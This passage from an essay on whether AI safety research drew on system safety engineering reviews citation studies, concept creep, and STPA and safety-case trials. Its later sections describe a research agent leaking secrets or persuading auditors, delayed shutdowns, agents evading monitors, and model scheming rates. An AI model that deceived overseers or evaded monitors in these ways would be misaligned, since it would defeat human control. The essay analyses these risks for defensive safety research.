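| 2013 | Armstrong, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* | Mathematics | 39 | 0 | None |
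| 2013 | Yampolskiy and Fox | Computer science, software | 89 | 0 | None |
| 2014 | MIRI, "Groundwork for AGI Safety Engineering" | MIRI staff | 22 | 2 | Concept used, at most |
| 2016 | Varshney | Electrical engineering | 20 | 3 | Concept used |
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems* | Physics, mathematics, machine learning, software | 170 | 0 | None |
| 2018 | Everitt and colleagues | AI theory | 210 | 0 | None |
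| 2018 | Dietterich | Machine learning | 6 | 2 | Concept used |
| 2021 | Williams and Yampolskiy | Computer science | 61 | 10 | Method carried out, on a generous reading |
| 2021 | Hendrycks and colleagues, *Unsolved Problems* | Machine learning | 210 | 5 (8 with the Boeing documents) | Concept used |
| 2022 | Hendrycks and Mazeika | Machine learning | 68 | 8 | Concept used |

Before 2018, 5 of 360 references were to system safety (1.4%), and three of those five were Varshney's. From 2018 on, 25 of 555 were (4.5%).

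Much of this apparent threefold rise comes from how the works were chosen. Most of the early works are in the table because later researchers read them, regardless of what they cited. Dietterich's note and the three works from 2021 and 2022 are there because they cite accident research. Without those four, the only work left from 2018 onwards is the survey by Everitt and colleagues, which cites no system safety research. Hendrycks was also lead author of two of the four, so 13 of the 25 later references reflect one researcher's reading.

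The table is better evidence about the works themselves. *Concrete Problems* shaped what many people studied, so its zero matters even if other papers of the time differed. Short reference lists need more care, since reclassifying one of Dietterich's six references would change his share by 17 percentage points. The table leaves out the two clearest uses of a safety engineering method, Barrett and Baum's fault trees and the hazard analysis of Codex, for which there is no comparable count. Because none of the authors is known to have trained as a safety engineer, the table can't show whether such training changes what people cite.

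### Counting papers by topic

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, avoided some of this hand-picking by searching Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019 in 11 areas, including value alignment, reward hacking, fairness and AI ethics. They found that research had grown quickly since 2015, with interpretability contributing most.

They adjusted their queries until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant. This limits the share of irrelevant papers in the results, but not the number of relevant papers the queries miss. A query that returns 1,000 papers, 900 of them relevant, meets the 90% standard whether it missed 100 other relevant papers or 10,000.

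Juric and colleagues left out verifiability, one of the areas closest to engineering, because they couldn't write a query that gave clean results. They also didn't search for hazard analysis or safety cases. The journals with the most technical papers were *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249, and *IEEE Access*, with 237, but a search built from AI topics would probably lead to journals like these. Since they counted papers and not their references, their study can't detect borrowing from safety engineering.

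They observe that much AI safety work appears only in preprints, blogs and blog comments, which they say makes "reinventing more likely". Yudkowsky's "mock catastrophe", which closely resembles Heinrich's reasoning about factory accidents, may be an example of such reinvention.

*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) analysed 608 Scopus documents, dated 1995 to June 2025, that use the phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 52 (8.6%) have the keyword "Safety Engineering".

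But keywords are a poor guide to what an author has read. Yampolskiy and Fox's paper, one of the 20 most cited documents in the set, has "Safety Engineering" in its title but cites no work on system safety. Azmi and colleagues present the keywords as the authors' own, but the list also includes "Article" and "Human", so the database's indexers probably added some of them. Their top 20 also leaves out *Concrete Problems*, presumably because it is a preprint, and that is a serious gap in a map of this field.

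*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) has a similar gap. It used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 as AI safety, and the share of accepted papers in that category rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. It then sorted the safety papers into 17 subdomains, from interpretability (657 papers) to AI welfare (2). None of the subdomains is hazard analysis or safety cases, so the model would have had to put a paper on safety cases under a subdomain such as monitoring or policy, or outside AI safety. The team published its data and code and suggests studying citation networks next. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which tracks the growth of AI safety research by country up to 2023, also measures volume.

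### Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh find a continuous tradition

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worried that people had come to equate AI safety with preventing human extinction, which might put off researchers with other concerns. Their review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), is meant to show how much broader the field is.

They searched Web of Science and Scopus on 1 November 2023 for papers that contained a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word about designing, deploying, operating or retiring a system. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no safety motivation, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

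The terms in the abstracts and titles formed four clusters, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh match each to older fields. Work on human and social concerns shares its purpose with aviation and medical safety. Work on reinforcement learning under constraints resembles control theory, work on supervised learning resembles reliability engineering, and work on attacks on models resembles cybersecurity. They conclude that AI safety is a "natural extension" of traditional technological safety.

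This argument rests on resemblance. They didn't check, for instance, whether the papers on supervised learning cite any reliability engineering. People with similar problems often reach similar ideas independently. Amodei and colleagues described accidents in which no part had failed, apparently without having read Leveson. Adjacent engineering also includes control theory and computer security, so even proof that the ideas came from those fields would not show that they came from system safety.

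The search terms also favour a finding of continuity. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by type of risk, the largest group was about noise and outliers, including classifiers that can handle wrongly labelled examples. A search for "robust" would return many of these. Statisticians have long used the word for methods that tolerate outliers, so some of these papers may draw more on statistics than on any kind of safety engineering.

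Even so, their collection includes some real safety engineering, such as Picardi and colleagues' patterns for safety arguments and a proposal for AI safety integrity levels, the grading system that IEC 61508 uses for equipment. One of the 11 starting papers came from a SAFECOMP workshop, and following its citations would tend to turn up more such work. But the rule against narrow applications tends to exclude hazard analyses, because most of them cover a single application, such as an automatic braking system.

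A researcher could look for borrowing in the reference lists of these 383 papers. However, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they say a truly comprehensive analysis should include.

### Collections built from laboratories and forums

For *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), a group of social science doctoral students collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, seeking those that practitioners regard as the canon. They began with landmark papers and added more from X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and searches for prominent researchers. They checked the result against four reading lists, including CHAI's bibliography and the references in a textbook by Hendrycks.

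The students then mapped who had written papers with whom. Each pair of authors on a paper with $n$ authors gets a link of strength

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}},$$

so two people who write a paper alone get a link of 1, while any two of ten authors get a link of one third. The map has 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. Universities are the most central institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produce many papers but work more among themselves.

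A map like this can show contact with safety engineering only if a safety engineer co-wrote one of the 200 papers. If a researcher learned STPA from Leveson and Thomas's handbook and applied it alone, the map would not show that influence. The selection makes contact less likely to appear, since few safety engineers are on LessWrong's reading lists. It would most likely appear through Hendrycks's textbook, because he treats AI safety as a special case of safety engineering.

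Readers raised some of these problems in the comments. One thought that adding papers from fellowship programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Another suggested analysing citations, and noted that *Concrete Problems* has about 5,000 citing papers. The students replied that they had considered this but couldn't find a convincing way to adjust for a paper's age, and that citations are much harder to interpret than co-authorship. That difficulty is a good reason to read the sentence around each citation, but co-authorship still doesn't measure what people read.

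An older collection, the *TAI safety bibliographic database*, had the even narrower purpose of recognising work relevant to transformative AI (TAI) and helping donors assess safety organisations. In a comment, one of its compilers called some of Hendrycks's papers "very borderline" and guessed that a later review would drop them as "too near-term-motivated". Because Hendrycks's later papers cite accident research, a collection that excluded him could make AI safety and accident research look more separate than they were.

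The choice of corpus can therefore determine a citation study's result. About two dozen of the 69 references in the York group's AMLAS guidance are to system safety work, compared with none of the 170 in *Concrete Problems*. System safety accounts for about 10% of the references if a researcher counts both documents as AI safety, and none if only *Concrete Problems* qualifies. Searching engineering databases for "safe" and "robust" will turn up many documents like the AMLAS guidance, while a search that starts from laboratories and forums will turn up many like *Concrete Problems*.

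### Clusters based on citations

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) came closest to measuring the connection. Toner and Acharya used a CSET map that groups the world's research papers according to which cite which, and looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system its goal through contact with people). They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used one of their keywords and at least half were about AI, then narrowed these to eight by reading titles and abstracts. The eight clusters contain 15,197 papers, some of them not about safety.

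The keywords included "safety margin", "graceful degradation" and "fail-safe", all familiar to engineers. But a cluster of papers about fail-safe railway signals would be excluded however often those terms appeared, because few of the papers would be about AI. Requiring enough of a cluster's papers to be about AI makes sense in a study of AI research, but it excludes most of the literature from which AI researchers might have borrowed.

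Toner and Acharya also found a ninth cluster, of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI. Its most cited work is Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, followed by *Concrete Problems*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 1988 book on robots by Hans Moravec. Amodei had wanted *Concrete Problems* to be closer to real systems than Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing, yet it appears with futurists' books among the cluster's most cited works. A separate cluster of 781 papers dealt with testing and verifying machine learning.

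This is evidence of a divide within AI research, though not necessarily of one between AI safety and safety engineering. CSET's map also records how strongly clusters are linked, but Toner and Acharya don't report the links between the ninth cluster and the clusters containing *Safety Science* or SAFECOMP papers.

### How the meaning of "safety" widened

These searches all depend on what "safety" means, and Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the word's meaning has been changing. Both work at the University of York, and Habli was one of Picardi's co-authors.

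The idea of concept creep comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam. In the 1970s "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child. People later applied the word to different kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or sending abuse online, and to milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act. Haslam calls the first change horizontal creep and the second vertical creep.

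Fearnley and Habli start from a common definition in safety engineering, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that, in AI, the word "safety" has spread horizontally to systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software or damage to democratic institutions, and to existential risk. They say it has also spread vertically, from injury and severe psychological damage to milder effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, such as those of talking to chatbots. They attribute this partly to the technology, since no earlier machine could hold a personal conversation with millions of people at once.

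Existential risk is an awkward example of a new kind of harm because human extinction seems to fit the old definition, which already covers harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli reply that the worry also covers the loss of human agency and of people's ability to create value and meaning. Those losses do go beyond the definition, though much of the concern about AI catastrophe is about people dying.

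Fearnley and Habli also start from a narrower definition than some engineers would accept. Leveson and Thomas define a loss broadly enough that an analyst could include unfair treatment. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that other definitions exist, but say theirs is the dominant one, especially in industry.

They see advantages in the wider meaning. Analysts may consider harms they used to ignore and how those harms interact. Writers of safety cases have to say which harms they mean, which should make their arguments clearer. But too broad a meaning can overload a discipline and cause quarrels within it. After the UK's AI summit in 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and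 find ways to keep laid-off workers. A company can also exploit a vague meaning by presenting an improvement in a model's general abilities as progress on safety.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the change is good or bad overall. They think that treating everything as a safety issue would make the concept useless in practice, and that keeping strictly to the old definition would miss serious harms. They advise researchers and policymakers to state which meaning they are using.

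The historical part of their argument is weaker. They justify starting from the engineering definition partly by citing Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh on AI safety's engineering roots, but that claim rests on resemblance. They also write that much work on AI safety relies on established methods from safety science, and they give *Unsolved Problems* as one of three examples. In that paper, however, Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed only concepts from safety science.

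Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligence in 2001 without citing any safety engineers. His part of the field and the engineers used "safety" to mean different things, and their literatures later began to overlap. The engineering meaning did not gradually widen there to include existential risk. Concept creep better describes government policy, where officials grouped bias, job losses and loss of control under one heading within a few years.

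Anyone who counts AI safety papers over time has to allow for changes in what the term covers. Suppose 5 of 100 AI safety papers cite system safety in one year. Five years later, authors also use "AI safety" for work on chatbots and loneliness, which adds 100 papers that don't cite system safety. The share falls from 5% to 2.5%, even though researchers read as much safety engineering as before.

### The study that is missing

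No published study appears to have directly measured citations between AI safety and system safety engineering in either direction. Such a study would be feasible because most of its components already exist.

Researchers would need to use several AI safety collections and report the result for each one separately. The 383 reviewed papers, the 2,328 conference papers and the 200 from the forum canon would be a good start. For the engineering side, they could use the main safety journals, SAFECOMP, the industrial standards and well-known books such as Leveson's and Perrow's. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) already covers the part of that literature on reusable templates for safety arguments. They would have to extract references from the full texts, because citation databases cover books and standards less well, and forum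 posts often contain links instead of formal references.

They would also need a comparison group, such as papers from the same conferences and years that are not about safety. Without one, it would be hard to tell whether the AI safety papers cited system safety unusually little. If 0.5% of their references were to system safety, that would be slightly higher than the figure for other machine learning papers if the latter were 0.4%, but 50 times as high if it were 0.01%.

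People would then have to read the citations and grade them as mentions, borrowed concepts or methods. If 383 papers had 60 references each and one reference in 200 was to system safety, there would be about 115 to grade, which two coders could do in a few days. Reading the citations would also deal with the ambiguity that led the doctoral students, and Roytburg and Miller (2025) in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, to study co-authorship instead.

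*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examines research practices using standards of evidence drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Navaie registered a coding plan in advance and has reported a pilot on ten alignment papers. Nine of them discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim.

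When a coder finds no cases among $n$ papers, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval Navaie uses is

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}.$$

For ten papers that upper limit is 27.8%, so the practice could still be fairly common. For 383 papers it would be 1%. The choice of marker matters as much as the sample size, because a new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. Navaie's count of zero may therefore partly reflect timing rather than neglect. He coded the pilot alone, but plans to use at least 30 papers and a second coder in the full study.

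Researchers counting citations of safety engineering would face the opposite problem, because some authors use a method without naming its source. The coders should therefore also look for unsafe commands, fault trees and lists of hazards in papers that cite no safety engineers. They would also have to find out what each author had studied, from CVs or by asking, to learn whether the AI safety researchers who cite Leveson were trained as engineers.

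## Lack of training or reasoned rejection: explanations for the missing methods

Even a complete citation count would not show why AI safety researchers borrowed so few methods from system safety engineering. They may have relied on what they had learned at university. The field's forums and funders may have kept them apart from people who knew the system safety literature. There may have been too few AI systems in use to analyse. Or the methods may not suit systems that learn, in which case researchers were right to leave them alone.

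All four explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Training | Researchers with engineering backgrounds use the methods. Others don't, or they leave out important steps. |
| Institutions | The field overlooks other neighbouring disciplines too, and borrows more when outsiders review its work. |
| Timing | Researchers start using the methods soon after companies release AI products. |
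| Unfitness | Researchers name the methods and explain why they rejected them, and competent attempts to use them fail. |

### Degrees and products

A lack of training explains the missing methods better than the missing ideas. In the clearest cases of borrowed methods, the researchers had relevant training. Anthony Barrett and Baum, who drew the fault trees of superintelligence, had both studied some engineering, and Khlaaf was a safety engineer before she analysed Codex. Training explains citations less well. Yampolskiy's 2013 paper with Fox cites no work on system safety and his 2021 paper with Williams cites ten works, though he presumably did not retrain as an engineer in between. Anyone who hears of Perrow can read *Normal Accidents* in a few days, whereas drawing up a good fault tree takes practice.

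Timing explains why nobody analysed a language model in 2014. It also fits OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex, which came out in the same year as the model. But people were using plenty of AI before 2020. Amodei's worries began with speech recognisers and photo software that were already on the market, and Tesla was selling cars with Autopilot.

Engineers can also analyze a system's hazards before it is finished. Systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), which Cody Fleming described in 2015, starts from a plan of who will run the system, what they may do and what information they will get. Armstrong's account of a guarded oracle, with its barriers, limited answers and random checks, would have given an analyst nearly enough detail to begin.

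### Forums, private funders and reviewers

The AI safety field developed largely outside journals and universities. By the early 2020s its members ran online forums, career advice services, forecasting projects and prize competitions. A computer science student could go from a reading group to a job at an AI company while getting most of their ideas about safety from this network.

Much of the money comes from a few donors. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

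In 2023 David Krueger, Critch's co-author on the extinction agenda, listed the reasons AI safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at machine learning venues. They said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were busy and didn't want to publish there. If machine learning conferences seemed too remote to bother with, a safety engineering conference such as SAFECOMP must have seemed even more remote.

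Researchers in other disciplines have had similar experiences with the field, as the institutional explanation predicts. Natural language processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, keep rediscovering existing methods. Another group has warned that studies of scheming by AI systems could repeat mistakes that researchers studying language in apes made 50 years ago.

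AI safety researchers have a fair defence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers have delegated their reviews to ChatGPT. Academics were also partly responsible for the distance between the two groups. Krueger says most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently.

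Researchers have good reason to post a paper online before review if they want to share it quickly, but they can still send a draft to a safety engineer. Ordinary peer review would probably not have helped much, though. The reviewers of Yampolskiy and Fox's paper and of the survey by Everitt and colleagues were presumably philosophers and AI researchers, who were no more likely than the authors to know the missing literature.

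### Why a neural network is hard to analyse

Among AI researchers, Kenton, Krakovna and colleagues (2024) best explain why the methods might not fit, in the Google DeepMind report *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They describe FMEA, STPA and normal accident theory, and accept that some of software safety engineering applies to AI. But they think its methods depend on people having explicitly programmed the software's control structure. In a neural network, training produces that structure and stores it in a huge number of weights that people can't interpret.

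Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is hard to know whether an assessment has covered everything, and that the network is fragile and complicated to repair. It doesn't divide into modules, so people struggle to trace an error to its cause. New abilities may appear at unpredictable times during training, although researchers dispute how often this happens.

An engineer who finds that an infusion pump allows a second dose too soon can look up the lockout code, correct it, and check that the alarm still works. When a language model gives bad medical advice, nobody can simply look up the part responsible, and retraining the model to stop the bad advice may change other answers.

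This is a serious objection to an FMEA of a network's parts. It has less force against STPA, because a whole model can be one box in the diagram. An analyst can ask what would happen if the model gave a dangerous command and doesn't need to know which weights produced it, although part of the cause then stays unexplained. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to reinforcement learning, says that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but that analysts have to reinterpret them for a trained network.

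The objection also came late. Kenton and colleagues cite *Unsolved Problems* for it, and *Unsolved Problems* dates from 2021. Researchers who reject a method for good reasons usually name the method, and few early authors did. MIRI gave its reasons for preferring mathematics, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky explained why they thought a reactor designer's approach would fail. But Amodei and colleagues gave a reason only for setting aside formal verification.

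Safety engineers have a stricter version of the same worry. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that the computers controlling critical physical systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing cannot show this. As with the random checks on Armstrong's oracle, $n$ tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence), so testers would need

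$$n \approx \frac{3}{10^{-9}} = 3 \times 10^9$$

tests. At one test a second, that would take 95 years.

Engineers therefore combine testing with a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this understanding currently infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment, using a limited set of examples.

They still see a role for safety engineers in AI. They would put as little trust as possible in the model and guard it with simpler systems that people understand, much as in the simplex architecture that Klein suggested to MIRI. Before anyone asked them about neural networks, engineers had already used a similar approach for "software of uncertain pedigree", their term for bought-in software whose development they knew little about.

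The approach works less well when the guard also needs machine learning, as when it has to recognise another vehicle to stop a self-driving car from hitting it. Bloomfield and Rushby also concede that another of their strategies, recovering from failures and learning from them, does not directly apply to existential or irreversible risks. Their research agenda includes new kinds of hazard analysis for AI, but they doubt that anyone can justify a claim such as "this model fails at most once in a million demands".

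### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), all at York, compare the two fields more directly in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They call the safety work of frontier AI companies "upstream" because it deals with a model before its uses are known. Traditional safety engineering, which deals with a particular product in a particular place, is "downstream".

| | Upstream | Downstream |
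|---|---|---|
| Starts from | What a model is capable of | Hazards in a particular use |
| Main evidence | Tests and attempted attacks on a trained model | Analysis of causes and effects throughout design |
| Main controls | Further training, filters and monitoring | Redundancy, diverse components and very reliable critical parts |

McDermid and colleagues know of nobody who has proposed an underlying safety science for upstream work. Bloomfield and Rushby had similarly complained two months earlier that the assurance methods lacked the theories needed to adequately assure a system's behaviour.

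Downstream engineers also struggle with general-purpose components. The car industry's ISO 26262 lets a supplier analyse a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the three York researchers had advised on a flat electric motor that a carmaker could fit to each wheel or to an axle. They found this harder than analysing an actual car. The analyst has to consider every possible arrangement, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

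McDermid and colleagues suggest a way to connect the two kinds of work, though they call the idea speculative. Analysts could add problems from the AI literature, such as distributional shift from *Concrete Problems*, to the prompts they use in a HAZOP hazard analysis, such as "too much" and "not provided". For a self-driving car trained in France and sold in Germany, they would ask whether road signs differ in meaning or size, and whether the car could still read them in time.

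Safety engineering methods will never fit all of AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which suits work on unfamiliar inputs, deliberate attacks and hidden trojans. The objection is that this view leaves out projects that a broader definition would include. For those projects, we could infer nothing about researchers' training from an absence of hazard analysis.

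### FMEA and STPA on an image generator

The year after Rismani and Shelby showed FMEA and STPA to AI practitioners for a few minutes each, they tried the methods themselves. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) analysed software that generates images from text. They looked at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and a filmmaker's use of the product to plan a video. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had developed or evaluated such models.

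The three FMEAs identified 47 failure modes and the three STPAs identified 47 unsafe commands, with some overlap. Many of the problems were well known, such as filters that let sexual images through. Others were new, as far as Rismani and colleagues could tell from the literature. For example, a filter that removes non-English text from the training data might also remove new English words. These often come from marginalised groups, so the software might serve artists from those groups badly. Someone testing the finished model would notice the problem only if they happened to try the missing words.

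STPA also exposed problems between teams that no test of the model would reveal. The people responsible for ethics might send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use, or the product team might never see what the output filter was blocking.

Rismani and colleagues left out the model's architecture because it was hard to divide into components or draw as a control structure. This is where we would expect difficulty if the argument about learned weights is right. They also couldn't confirm that the failures they predicted would happen, and could only compare them with failures others had reported.

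Rismani spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. Four of the six authors had used the methods in training programmes or industry, but none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They also scored detection the usual way round this time. They thought experienced safety engineers would have improved the analysis, but people with modest training could evidently make a useful start. Lacking years of practice may therefore have mattered less before 2020 than not knowing that the methods existed or not seeing their relevance.

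Other researchers had a similar experience with narrower systems. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to software that monitors prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and in both cases found hazards that nobody had recognised.

### STPA inside AI companies

From 2025, researchers tried STPA on the dangers that alignment researchers care about most. Much of the support came from AI safety organisations. Simon Mylius did his work on a fellowship from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and other trials came out of Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. This support counts against the idea that the field's private institutions kept safety engineering out, at least by then.

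*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) starts from a sketch of a safety case by Tomek Korbak and colleagues. In their scenario, an AI agent does research inside an AI company that doesn't know whether it can trust the agent. Other models, ordinary software and human auditors watch the agent to stop it from leaking secrets.

Mylius drew the people and teams in the same diagram as the software and asked the four questions about each command, including the command to shut the agent down. The team in charge might notice an attempted leak but delay the shutdown, because managers want the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. A human auditor might approve suspicious work because the agent has been persuasive. A company would miss both dangers if it measured only how well its monitoring model spots bad code.

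The comparison with the earlier sketch makes STPA look slightly better than it should. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, and nobody checked what a person with the same amount of time and no particular method would have found. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have led to the same causes. The demonstration also assumed that 18 hazards had already been identified, and it followed only one in detail. No developer supplied information about a real system.

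Companies might object that STPA is slow and subjective, and that it requires expertise they don't have. Mylius's best evidence on the effort involved is a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But they were analysing the reliability of Google's services, so the result may not carry over to a frontier model.

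In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Steve Barrett (not the Barrett who co-authored the fault trees), Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts to help analysts think of causes that are specific to AI. The prompts cover each part of a control loop, including the controller's decisions, its picture of the situation, its sensors, and delays. As an example, they analysed AI agents that monitor chats for an intelligence agency.

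Barrett and colleagues chose STPA because older methods work best when a system's behaviour is mostly predictable and people have programmed its objectives. They acknowledge that their framework covers only one simple kind of control system during operation, which excludes groups of agents and AIs that improve themselves, and that it doesn't address alignment. They call its use for general AI an open question on which there can't yet be any evidence.

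Sean Fillingham, one of Barrett's co-authors, then took part in the most ambitious of these trials. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, imagined a typical frontier company that uses an AI coding agent internally, basing it on what real companies had published. They applied three methods:

- With STECA, they looked for gaps in the published account of who controls what. They found a role with the authority to widen a model's deployment but none with the authority to narrow it, and nobody responsible for keeping the rules behind the safeguards up to date.
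- With STPA, they found that a command to stop the agent could come too late, because a warning is waiting in a queue or because the company takes too long to decide.
- With the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up, they found that the same company policies govern the developers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring. If busy managers relax those policies little by little, all the safeguards weaken together.

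The gradual weakening is the kind of common cause that Hendrycks and his co-authors had not told companies to look for. It is less certain that no one has the authority to narrow a deployment, since a company may have given someone that authority without saying so publicly.

Carlucci and colleagues also give the clearest example of a reasoned rejection. Before starting, they considered and rejected fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP. Fault trees need an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. FMEA concentrates on components, and HAZOP assumes that each part has a clear purpose and that nothing is working against the analysts. They also decided against estimating probabilities, because no catastrophic loss of control has happened and there is no agreed way to break one down into steps. They chose other methods from the same discipline, so their reasons would not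 justify ignoring safety engineering altogether.

The methods Carlucci and colleagues did choose had limits too. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors, the case many alignment researchers fear most. It also assumes that technology behaves consistently, which the team had to stop assuming for the AI agent. FRAM is meant for observing real work, but they had only documents. They didn't rank the dangers because they had no data on how often things go wrong.

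STPA handles a hostile agent better, since an analyst can include deception among the causes of an unsafe command, as Mylius did. But analysts can list only the tricks they think of or get from language models, which Carlucci and colleagues used to suggest scenarios. An agent cleverer than the analysts might find others. The trials weaken this part of the unfitness explanation least, although it also applies to any test of a model.

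### Safety cases for frontier models

AI companies and governments took up the safety case more readily than STPA. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for frontier AI in 2024, as did Marie Buhl and colleagues. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute began researching them. The institute's researchers have since written templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack.

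Setting out an argument makes its weak points easier to find. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four arguments a developer could make: that a model can't do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, that it can be trusted to behave, or that a trustworthy AI adviser vouches for it. McDermid and colleagues point out that the first depends on how skilled the testers were. They doubt the argument from an AI adviser even more, because two models trained on the same data are likely to share limitations. This is a common-cause failure, which an ordinary test score for the adviser would not reveal.

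In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that alignment researchers have mostly borrowed the name and basic idea of the safety case. Their main complaint is that these researchers build the case around the decision to release a finished model, whereas engineers start it at the beginning of a project and update it until the system goes out of service. They say an aircraft is safe because of choices its designers made over years, and not crashing in tests is only part of the evidence.

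They also found mistakes in the details. In one template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Someone trained to write safety cases would be unlikely to leave that argument out. These gaps support the training explanation more strongly than anything else in the trials, because the researchers wanted to use the method and cited the right literature but still missed parts of the method.

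However, safety engineers don't always agree on what the method requires. Clymer and colleagues suggested that a separate team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. A year earlier, Habli had written with McDermid and Jia that the approach "might have considerable merit" for advanced AI.

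Feakins and colleagues offer their own example, an argument that a frontier model won't cause a catastrophe by deceiving its developers or by helping someone to make weapons. It covers development, deployment and what happens afterwards. But the evidence comes from existing AI research, and a better structure can only help reviewers see how weak that evidence is, not strengthen it. For example, they mention a training technique with which OpenAI and Apollo Research cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. A rate of 1% would be 10,000 times higher than one in a million, the figure that Bloomfield and Rushby use to illustrate a rare failure.

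Some AI safety researchers reject safety cases for other reasons. They doubt that companies in a hurry could secure their models and rule out scheming well enough to justify high confidence, and they worry that writing a persuasive document distracts from collecting evidence. Engineers call this problem "paper safety". For example, the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case that did not identify the danger.

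Much of the frontier AI work that Feakins and colleagues discuss consists of sketches and templates, so it can't show whether writing a full safety case would reveal dangers that ordinary evaluation misses. The STPA trials have a similar limitation, because nobody outside the companies could check the results against a real system.

Mylius proposes a pilot to fill this gap. One or two people inside a company would analyse a single threat, interview the staff who know the system, compare their findings with the hazards the company had already identified, and record the cost. Running two such pilots on the same system, one led by a safety engineer and the other by a machine learning researcher who had taken a short course, would also show how much difference training makes.
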